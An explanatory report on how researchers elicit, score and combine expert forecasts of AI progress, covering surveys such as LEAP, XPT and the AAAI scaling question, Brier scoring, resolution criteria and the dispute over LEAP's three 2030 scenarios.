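# How to elicit and combine expert forecasts of AI progress when experts disagree

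## The disagreement over AI progress and how experts' forecasts are collected

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating when AI systems will reach particular abilities and how capable they will become. Some forecasters extend measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train models, but they still have to judge which trends matter and how long they will last. Much of the evidence that reaches governments is therefore expert opinion, which researchers collect through surveys, panels, tournaments and markets. The experts' answers differ by decades and change with the wording of the question, so readers need to know how researchers collected a forecast to interpret it.

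The widest public gap is between the people who run the leading AI companies and the experts whom researchers have surveyed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) places the company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Later statements fall in the same range. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed his company had already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual work. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, so in about 2028 or 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects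 AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Earlier in the year he had reportedly said three to five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that what he calls "powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median forecast for AGI in its panel of several hundred experts is 2050, on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

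Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could work out general relativity by itself. Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The panel's definition sets a minimum performance in office-type occupations and a maximum cost. Two people could therefore agree about every future event and still name different years. However, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The review, produced for the research organisation RAND,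 was largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction.

A government cannot wait for the experts to settle their disagreement. Amodei observes that the US Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could get all the way to his "country of geniuses" in that time. He sells AI and benefits if people believe it will soon be powerful, but the point about timing would hold whoever made it. If a law takes four years to go from first draft to enforcement, a government that starts in 2027 will have its law working in 2031, after every date the company leaders name and about two decades before the panel's. Starting early is also risky, because rules written before anyone understands the technology may be bad, and Hassabis holds that wrong regulation is worse than none.

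Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI progress with defence planning, in which officials prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. On that view, a single forecast date is of little use. They add that a probability alone is not much use to an official either, because a 20% chance of some event leaves open whether a given policy would raise or lower it. An official needs at least a clearly described event, a deadline, a probability, and an explanation of how far the experts differ and why. It helps if the experts also say how the probability would change under different policies.

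### Ways of asking

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts, and often for combining them. It differs from asking an adviser for an opinion in that the organisers fix the steps beforehand and apply them to everyone. The full set of rules is the protocol: the question, the choice of panel, the discussion if there is one, the scoring, the method of combination and the form of the report. The main families are these:

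- In a one-off survey, organisers put the same questions once to many experts, who answer separately.
- In a repeated panel, organisers go back to the same people at intervals, which lets them see who has changed their mind.
- In a Delphi exercise, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, for two or more rounds.
- In a facilitated workshop, a small group gives private estimates, discusses the differences under a trained facilitator, and then revises or agrees on a joint judgment.
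- In a forecasting tournament, participants compete on a fixed list of questions, and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the answers are in.
- In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would change their views on the main one.
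- Under performance weighting, organisers test each expert on seed questions, to which only the organisers know the answers, and give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well.

Organisers often mix these methods. A tournament can include rounds of discussion, and organisers can use performance weighting to combine answers collected by almost any method.

### Probabilities, medians and scores

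The following sections use the same example, called the scaling question: will a system built by current approaches reach a stated level of capability by the end of 2030? All the probabilities given for it are invented.

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that states how likely a person thinks an event is. An expert who answers the scaling question with 30% also thinks there is a 70% chance that the event won't happen, so neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong. If the stakes are small, this expert should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the system arrives in time.

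The usual summary for forecasts of a date or quantity is the median, the value with half the answers on each side. If seven experts give the years 2028, 2030, 2034, 2040, 2052, 2060 and 2090, the median is 2040. The quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, are 2030 and 2060. If the last expert says 2300 instead of 2090, the median stays at 2040, but the mean jumps from about 2048 to about 2078. Organisers tend to report medians for dates because one extreme answer can shift the mean this much.

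Quartiles can also describe a single expert's uncertainty, which is easily confused with disagreement among experts. For example, one expert might give a 25% chance that the event comes by 2032, 50% by 2040, and 75% by 2060. The quartiles of the seven answers instead show how much the experts disagree with one another. A panel could agree on 2040 while each member remained very unsure of it. The phrase "the median expert says 2050" usually means that 2050 is the middle one of the experts' own medians, which does not show how unsure any of them is.

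Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of 40 events is well calibrated at that level if 28 of them happen, and overconfident if only 20 do. Measuring calibration takes many settled questions, so one answer to the scaling question can't show it. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

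The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% always scores 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a person gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Let *p* be the person's true belief and *q* the number they report. Their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first part doesn't depend on what they report. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

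Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the organisers scored forecasts by the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. For someone who believes 70%, the two rules compare as follows.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

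A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 70%. If a tournament instead scored the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100%, so the tournament would reward exaggeration.

### The studies that recur

Four collections of expert opinion on AI supply most of the evidence in the sections that follow.

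The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a repeated survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year took part. For questions about timing, the organisers randomly assigned half the respondents to give probabilities for set years and the other half to give years for set probabilities.

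The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in catastrophic risks, including risks from AI, and superforecasters, people with a record of very high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their numbers.

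The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, since June 2025. At launch, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues say they sought experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They ask panelists for written reasons as well as numerical forecasts.

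The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025. It had 475 respondents, according to the news article *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). One question was whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and respondents chose from answers such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead of giving a probability.

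ESPAI and the AAAI survey collect many separate opinions cheaply. LEAP and XPT have fewer participants and ask more of each. A large sample does not fix every problem. For example, Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill.

### Three tests for a protocol

Calibration is the most obvious standard for comparing protocols, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. Organisers can score the same people on questions that close within a year or two, but it is uncertain how well a good record on next year's benchmark results predicts good judgment over twenty years.

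Resistance to framing is easier to measure. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change of wording or format that should not matter. For example, an expert who gives a 50% chance by 2040 should also answer 2040 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Organisers can test for framing effects by splitting the panel at random, as AI Impacts did, giving each half a different wording or format, and comparing the answers. This works even for events decades away because it does not require knowing the outcome. It can show that the two formats produce different forecasts, but not which forecast is better. A protocol does well if the halves give similar answers, or at least if the organisers measure the gap and publish it with the result.

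The last test of a protocol is how it handles vague questions. Policymakers want to know things like whether scaling current approaches is enough, which leaves unclear what it should be enough for, by when, and how to tell a current approach from a new one. Organisers can keep the wording and let each expert interpret it, write resolution criteria (rules fixed in advance for how a judge will settle the question), or leave the judging to a later vote of experts. Each option has a drawback. Loose wording yields answers that nobody can score, while a tight criterion, such as a threshold on a particular benchmark, may be easy to score but miss what worried the policymaker. This test is needed alongside calibration and framing because a panel that took only neat, short-range questions could do very well on those two without addressing the question that led a government to consult it.

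## Rewriting a vague question: is scaling current approaches enough?

The question in the March 2025 AAAI survey was vague, but the result was widely reported. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). The society took this as a sign that respondents doubted whether today's machine learning is enough for general intelligence.

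It isn't clear how many people the 76% represents, because AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the theme on reasoning, and 31% answered the one on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot. If the share who answered the AGI theme was in that range, the 76% is about 110 to 200 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports it as 76% of all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people.

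Live Science also reported that the researchers doubted the scaling up of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, although AAAI had written about current AI approaches in general. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions language models, while its text refers to current AI approaches. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, turns an estimate of likelihood into a judgment that the whole field is going about AGI the wrong way. An expert who thinks that LLMs will stall but some wider combination of today's methods will succeed would reject AAAI's statement and accept Live Science's.

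The organisers meant something wider by "current approaches" than the journalists did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, networks that pass a signal straight through from input to output. He argues that these circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that the resulting gaps let ordinary players beat "superhuman" Go programs. His objection therefore applies to Go programs as well as chatbots. Francesca Rossi, who led the study as AAAI's president, believes that AGI would need neural networks combined with structured reasoning, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. Many respondents seem to agree with her. Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning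 would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. However, engineers already use logic solvers to check computer hardware and software, so a respondent could fairly count symbolic methods as a current approach too.

### Taking the sentence apart

For years "scaling" meant making a model and its training run bigger. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes scaling laws as covering data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as well as computing power. They are power laws, so each doubling of an input cuts the model's prediction error by the same fraction. If that fraction were 5%, for example, ten doublings of computing power, or about a thousand times as much, would leave about 60% of the original error (0.95¹⁰). The laws predict only this error, so a forecaster still has to guess how a 40% drop would affect a system's ability to run a legal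 case. Sarma and colleagues regard the link between such measures and general intelligence as unclear.

While AAAI was preparing its study, "scaling" was picking up another meaning. In December 2024, Willison (2024) described a new dominant view that model scaling was dead and that "inference scaling", which means letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, was taking over. Developers were also putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two respondents could expect the same events and still give AAAI opposite answers if one counted only bigger models as scaling and the other counted all three.

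"Current approaches" is just as elastic. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with it chatbots, in 2022
- chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, in 2024

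Someone who dates the current approach from 2010 can treat everything since as refinement, while someone who dates it from 2022 has to treat chain of thought as a new approach. The meaning of "current" also depends on when a claim was made. AI Impacts records a 2018 argument by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, that reaching human level with current methods would take more data than anyone could generate or acquire. Whether later models count against his argument depends on whether they still use the methods of 2018.

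Currently, the hardest case to classify is agents, systems in which one or more models plan, use tools and act over many steps. *Position* (2026) presents agentic AI as a route to AGI, in contrast to scaling a single model, which the paper predicts will bring diminishing gains. But the scaling optimists whom Sarma and colleagues describe already include tool use and chain of thought in their case for scaling. If a team of agents reached AGI in 2029, both camps could claim to have predicted it.

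"AGI" has no agreed definition either. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions. One requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical person, another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another requires changes as large as the Industrial Revolution. One group of researchers built a score from human intelligence tests, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. Forecasters also differ in which event they predict. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability first exists, and economists when it affects the economy. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

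AAAI's statement has no date, so "unlikely" could mean unlikely within ten years or unlikely ever. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% of respondents thought this very or somewhat unlikely, while 45% thought it very or somewhat likely. That 49% is far below AAAI's 76%, though the comparison is loose because the center asked different people and didn't restrict them to scaling.

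Finally, "unlikely" can mean a wide range of probabilities. If the 76% all meant 40% and everyone else meant 60%, the average would be about 45%. If the 76% all meant 5% and everyone else meant 55%, the average would be 17%. AAAI's headline figure would be the same in both cases, but a government would probably prepare differently for them.

The 76% figure also doesn't imply that AGI is far away. Astral Codex Ten argues that even if LLMs can never become AGI, what matters is how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. The last two landmarks on its list came two years apart. An expert could consistently call scaling alone "very unlikely" to work and still expect one more discovery of that size to bring AGI by 2030.

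### Why the pure case may never happen

The claim that scaling is enough is partly counterfactual, because it concerns what would happen if laboratories added computing power and changed nothing else. In practice they change their methods all the time, and a company that finds a better way to train will use it in its next large run. Things could turn out in four ways by a given deadline.

| | Laboratories kept their old methods | Laboratories changed their methods |
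|---|---|---|
| AGI arrived | Scaling was enough | Disputed: scaling alone might have worked, perhaps later |
| AGI did not arrive | Scaling was not enough at that size | Scaling alone would almost certainly have failed too |

Only the right-hand column is realistic. If AGI doesn't arrive, the sceptics can say that scaling wasn't enough by that date. If it does arrive, they can credit the new methods. The literal wording makes it very hard for the optimists to be proved right, so an expert who notices this has a reason to answer "unlikely" whatever they expect to happen.

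Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They want to know whether the resulting models do well on new kinds of problem, on reasoning about causes and on long tasks with many steps. If the models fail, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. Success would be harder to interpret, because any company that spends that much on a run will also use its newest methods.

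### What has happened since March 2025

AI capabilities have grown quickly since the survey. Live Science reported that some respondents blamed the limits on scaling for the absence of GPT-5, OpenAI's rumoured next model. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed in 2026. OpenAI's o1 scored roughly 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 37%. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, in terms of the time a human professional would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

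Over the same period, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at inference and agents. An optimist can say that these systems are still neural networks trained with ever more computing power, and that they improved roughly on schedule. A sceptic can say that the improvements came after enlarging the models alone had begun to disappoint, and so were due to new methods. Both accounts fit the benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides expected benchmark scores to keep improving, so further gains do little to settle the argument.

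Sceptics also point out that the models' abilities are uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His view carries some weight because Forethought names him among those who credit the scaling laws with recent progress. Live Science later covered a survey of reasoning failures whose researchers called neural networks "clearly part of the AGI picture" but doubted that scale alone would fix every failure. Investors are hedging too. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes bets on world models (systems that learn how the world behaves), pure reinforcement learning, and neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logic. An optimist would reply that critics have named such missing pieces for years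 while the systems kept improving. AAAI's wording is too vague to settle this disagreement, so the rest of this section is about better wording.

### Repairing the question

**Fixed resolution criteria.** The most basic repair is to write rules that a third party could apply without asking the organisers what they meant. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) starts from "proto-questions", which are clear in general meaning but which nobody could settle objectively. AAAI's question is of this kind. The paper's AI agents wrote 14,073 proto-questions, added precise criteria to each, and kept only the 1,499 that other agents rated highly for clarity and quality.

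Even after this filtering, the researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions need to be annulled because they have no valid answer. The rate has been about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions and found three to annul, all because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the approved sources for the other two did not publish what the question required. Those questions closed within about three months. A source could disappear in the years before a question about 2030 closes, so its organisers should name a fallback.

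The Forecasting Research Institute has written a usable standard for AGI for its LEAP panel. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. For a report that takes a professional ten hours at $60 an hour, the limit would be $3,000.

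Requiring a system to pass in "every" occupation is stricter than it looks. Suppose a judge tests 100 tasks in each of 300 occupations, and the system's true success rate is 95% in all of them, well above the 90% bar. In any one occupation, it has about a 1.1% chance of scoring below 90% by chance alone. Its chance of passing all 300 is 0.9885³⁰⁰, or about 3%. A careful judge would need much larger samples, or a rule that allows for chance. The answer would also be no if a system transformed nearly every office job but failed in one.

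Precise criteria make a question somewhat less relevant. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting sites have to narrow AGI to something checkable and that narrower targets are easier to reach, so the sites' dates are probably too early for AGI in the broad sense. Metaculus had a median of about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI. Precise criteria are also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If a question depends on one benchmark, developers may train for that benchmark and reach the threshold without the general ability it is meant to measure.

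**Splitting the question.** Whether AGI arrives by a given date and how its developers built it are separate questions, and an expert can hold any combination of views on them. Splitting questions also seems to improve accuracy slightly. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster break questions into sub-questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This is weak evidence about human experts forecasting years ahead, because the test used AI forecasters and short-range questions.

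The drawback is that the second part, about methods, can be scored only if a qualifying system exists by the deadline. Experts also find it hard to imagine a world they think improbable. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 3% chance may not have thought much about what would cause it.

**Conditional questions.** Organisers can ask what would happen if developers reached a stated level of training compute. For example, if a developer completes a training run of at least 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2029, will a qualifying system exist by the end of 2030? This is closer to what people mean by scaling because it ties the forecast to computing power. The organisers must say whether reinforcement learning counts towards the total, and a judge would have to trust the developer's figures. Sarma and colleagues call compute thresholds a crude measure because the same amount of compute can produce very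 different capabilities, companies can game the threshold, and the inputs are often secret.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for causal claims. Suppose experts give AGI a 50% chance if the run takes place and 10% if it doesn't. An official might conclude that a cap on training runs would cut the chance by 40 points. But investors tend to pay for a run of that size when earlier models have done well, so part of the gap comes from those earlier results. To ask whether scaling current approaches is enough, the organisers would have to make the forecast conditional on a run that used only today's methods, and it is hard to see who would pay for one. If the condition is never met, the forecast lapses without being scored.

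Organisers can also replace a single question about the distant future with several measurements that can be taken sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest METR's time horizons, private benchmarks that developers can't train on, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also give examples of events that should make planners reconsider a long timeline, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. LEAP already includes one such question. Its median expert gives a 50% chance that a model will manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster gives the same chance by 2028. Questions like these resolve early enough for organisers to score the forecasts.

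But leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and METR's measure covers only software. The organisers also have to decide how much weight to give each indicator. Two experts could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether together they amount to AGI, in which case the question is still vague about how to weigh the indicators.

### The scaling question

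The running example combines fixed criteria with a split. It has two parts:

- **Part A.** By 31 December 2030, will a system outperform the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the human cost?
- **Part B.** If so, will its developers have built it by current approaches, as a written list defines them?

Part A uses LEAP's thresholds, and any term it does not define has LEAP's meaning. Part B depends on the list, which the organisers write and freeze before anyone answers. The list could look like this.

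| Feature of the system | Current approach? |
|---|---|
| A larger transformer or more training data | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Chain of thought and longer computing time per problem | Yes |
| Tools, document search, and several copies of a model working as a team | Yes |
| A logic program or proof checker that the model uses as a tool | Yes |
| A symbolic reasoning engine that makes the main decisions | No |
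| A network trained mainly to predict abstract states of the world instead of text or other raw data | No |

For anything else, the organisers can use a removal test, in which a feature counts as new if the system fails Part A without it. Some of these choices are debatable. *Position* would classify teams of agents the opposite way, and many AAAI respondents might object to the row on logic programs. The most important thing is that everyone answers using the same list and that the organisers publish it with the results. An expert who would classify a feature differently can say so and give a second forecast.

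Suppose that two groups answer, one from AI laboratories and one from universities. All the numbers are invented.

| | Laboratory group | Academic group |
|---|---|---|
| Part A: a qualifying system exists | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Part B: current approaches, if it exists | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both (A × B) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| It exists, but through a new approach | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No such system by the deadline | 0.60 | 0.85 |

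The probability for the full scaling question is the product of the two parts, 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 for the laboratories and 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 for the academics. On a verbal scale like AAAI's, both groups could have ticked "unlikely" or "very unlikely", even though the laboratories' figure is more than five times as high. The groups give almost the same chance, 8% and 9%, to a qualifying system arriving through a new approach, so nearly all their disagreement about 2030 is about how far the current approach will get by then.

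Judging the outcome would still be difficult. For Part B, an outside judge would need to know how the developers trained the system, and laboratories guard that information closely. Part A would require slow and expensive tests in hundreds of occupations, comparing the system with strong professionals performing at their 2025 level. LEAP's organisers avoid that expense by asking panelists to forecast whether a majority of the panel will one day agree that AGI exists.

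## Questions settled by a later vote of experts

When nobody can measure whether a vague condition holds, organisers can name a judge in advance and ask forecasters what the judge will say. The judge may be one person or, for a panel-resolved question, a panel that votes at the deadline. Forecasters who disagree about what AGI means can then still forecast the same event, because a public statement or a vote count is easy to check.

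The organisers of the 2022 tournament XPT used a single judge, asking whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. To answer, a forecaster has to predict not only AI progress but also what Bostrom counts as AGI, how willing he is to commit himself in public, and whether he will still be alive. The outcome may also depend on the choice of judge. If the judge were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the answer would already be yes.

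A panel's verdict depends less on one person's habits than a single judge's does, and the LEAP organisers use several kinds of panel. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If the answer is unclear, five mathematicians from the relevant field will vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. A vote is fairly safe here because they will have a finished proof to examine and a narrow question to answer.

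Other LEAP questions are to be settled by the panel itself. In the first wave, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The organisers turned the most common answers into a list, as one of them explained in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. They then asked what share of the expert panel would agree, in January 2031, that each item was still a serious limitation. The organisers decided that no vote could settle one question, on how AI's effect on society will compare with that of past technologies, so they left it unscored and offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful written reasons.

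### LEAP's question about AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

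The 2050 figure is conditional on the vote eventually going that way, but people often quote it without that condition. If there is an 80% chance that the vote ever goes that way, and a 50% chance that it does so by 2050 under that condition, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

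The institute's summary of the results contains two definitions of AGI. The main one is the 90th-percentile standard also used in the scaling question, which limits the cost to five times that of a human. A footnote defines AGI's arrival as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of quality but has no cost limit and doesn't mention individual occupations. A system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and engineers at fifty times their fees could meet the footnote's definition and still fail the main one. The main definition is safer to use with the 2050 figure because the institute presented it with the question.

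A vote saves the organisers the cost of testing. It also relaxes the rule that the system must pass in every occupation, since a sensible panelist would probably vote yes if it failed only in some obscure trade. But forecasters must then guess how future panelists will apply the definition. By 2050 most of today's panelists may have left, and their successors may expect much more of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

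The make-up of the panel can also decide a close vote. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel in the first wave and 30% in the second. As an invented example, suppose 70% of computer scientists and 40% of everyone else agree that AGI exists. A majority of the first panel (52%) would then vote yes, but only 49% of the second would. The organisers have promised to recruit or reweight a panel if the membership changes a lot, but this helps only if they set the target proportions beforehand.

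### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

The panel's first wave, in summer 2025, included a question about how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, based on what AI could do rather than how widely people used it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and AI researchers do years of work in months or less.

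The questionnaire asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match when the institute surveys them in December 2030. In their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues instead described the answers as the chance that the world would most closely resemble each scenario, with the average expert giving 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. A footnote described them in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

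Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a forecast share of the vote is not a probability. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the national vote is not giving him a 55% chance of winning the election. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that figure. Bouchard had also noticed that the first report left out the words "best matching", which matter because the world could turn out slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. Another complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed too much progress.

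A forum writer who uses the name titotal worked through how the three versions differ. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert also thinks that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

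or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that figure comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. With these error rates, any belief below two-thirds produces a higher forecast for the panel, and any belief above two-thirds produces a lower one.

### How the scoring rule changes the best answer

The question panelists actually received is harder because it asks for a share of the votes. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of panelists to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to do so otherwise. The expert has to give a single number, even though they don't expect a share between those two figures. The best number depends on how the organisers will score it.

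| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.247 |

Under squared error, the expert's best answer is the average of the possible shares, 36%. Under absolute error, it is the median, 20%, because the expert thinks a 20% share is more likely than not. Neither answer matches the expert's real belief in rapid progress, which is 23%.

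Absolute error would also hide most of what the organisers want to know. An expert who gave rapid progress a 49% chance would answer 20%, and one who gave it 51% would answer 90%. Under squared error they would answer about 54% and 56%, so their answers would at least change in step with their beliefs. The institute scores this question by squared error, according to titotal.

Few respondents probably did this calculation during the survey. The question and its scenarios filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The published average therefore probably mixes respondents' own beliefs, their forecasts of the panel's verdict and their forecasts of the vote share.

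An answer of 23% could have reflected very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress, even if the panelist followed the instructions perfectly. A panelist who trusted the panel completely would also put that chance at 23%. One who expected the error rates in the example would put it at about 4%, since 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 is roughly 0.23. One who expected only half the panel to recognise rapid progress, and 5% to see it where there was none, would put it at 40%.

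This matters because the Forecasting Research Institute still uses the scenarios. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An official who wants an overall figure needs to know how likely each scenario is. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 4% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of about 2.3%, and a 40% chance gives 5.2%.

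### The institute's defence and its correction

The researchers at the institute defended the design by saying that they wanted a question they could score, and that they expected people still to disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true. If they had asked only for personal beliefs, they could not have told which experts judged well. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking what the panel will say separates a person's own views from those of their peers. He imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say, and researchers can reward him for getting it right.

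titotal accepted that scorable questions are valuable but doubted that one question could separate the two things. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is a coin toss and the panel is reliable. It might also come from someone with firm views about AI who thinks the panel will vote at random. Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence behind it, and that this point did not greatly affect them. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood. But this was one of 18 questions, and one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was always likely to be among the most quoted.

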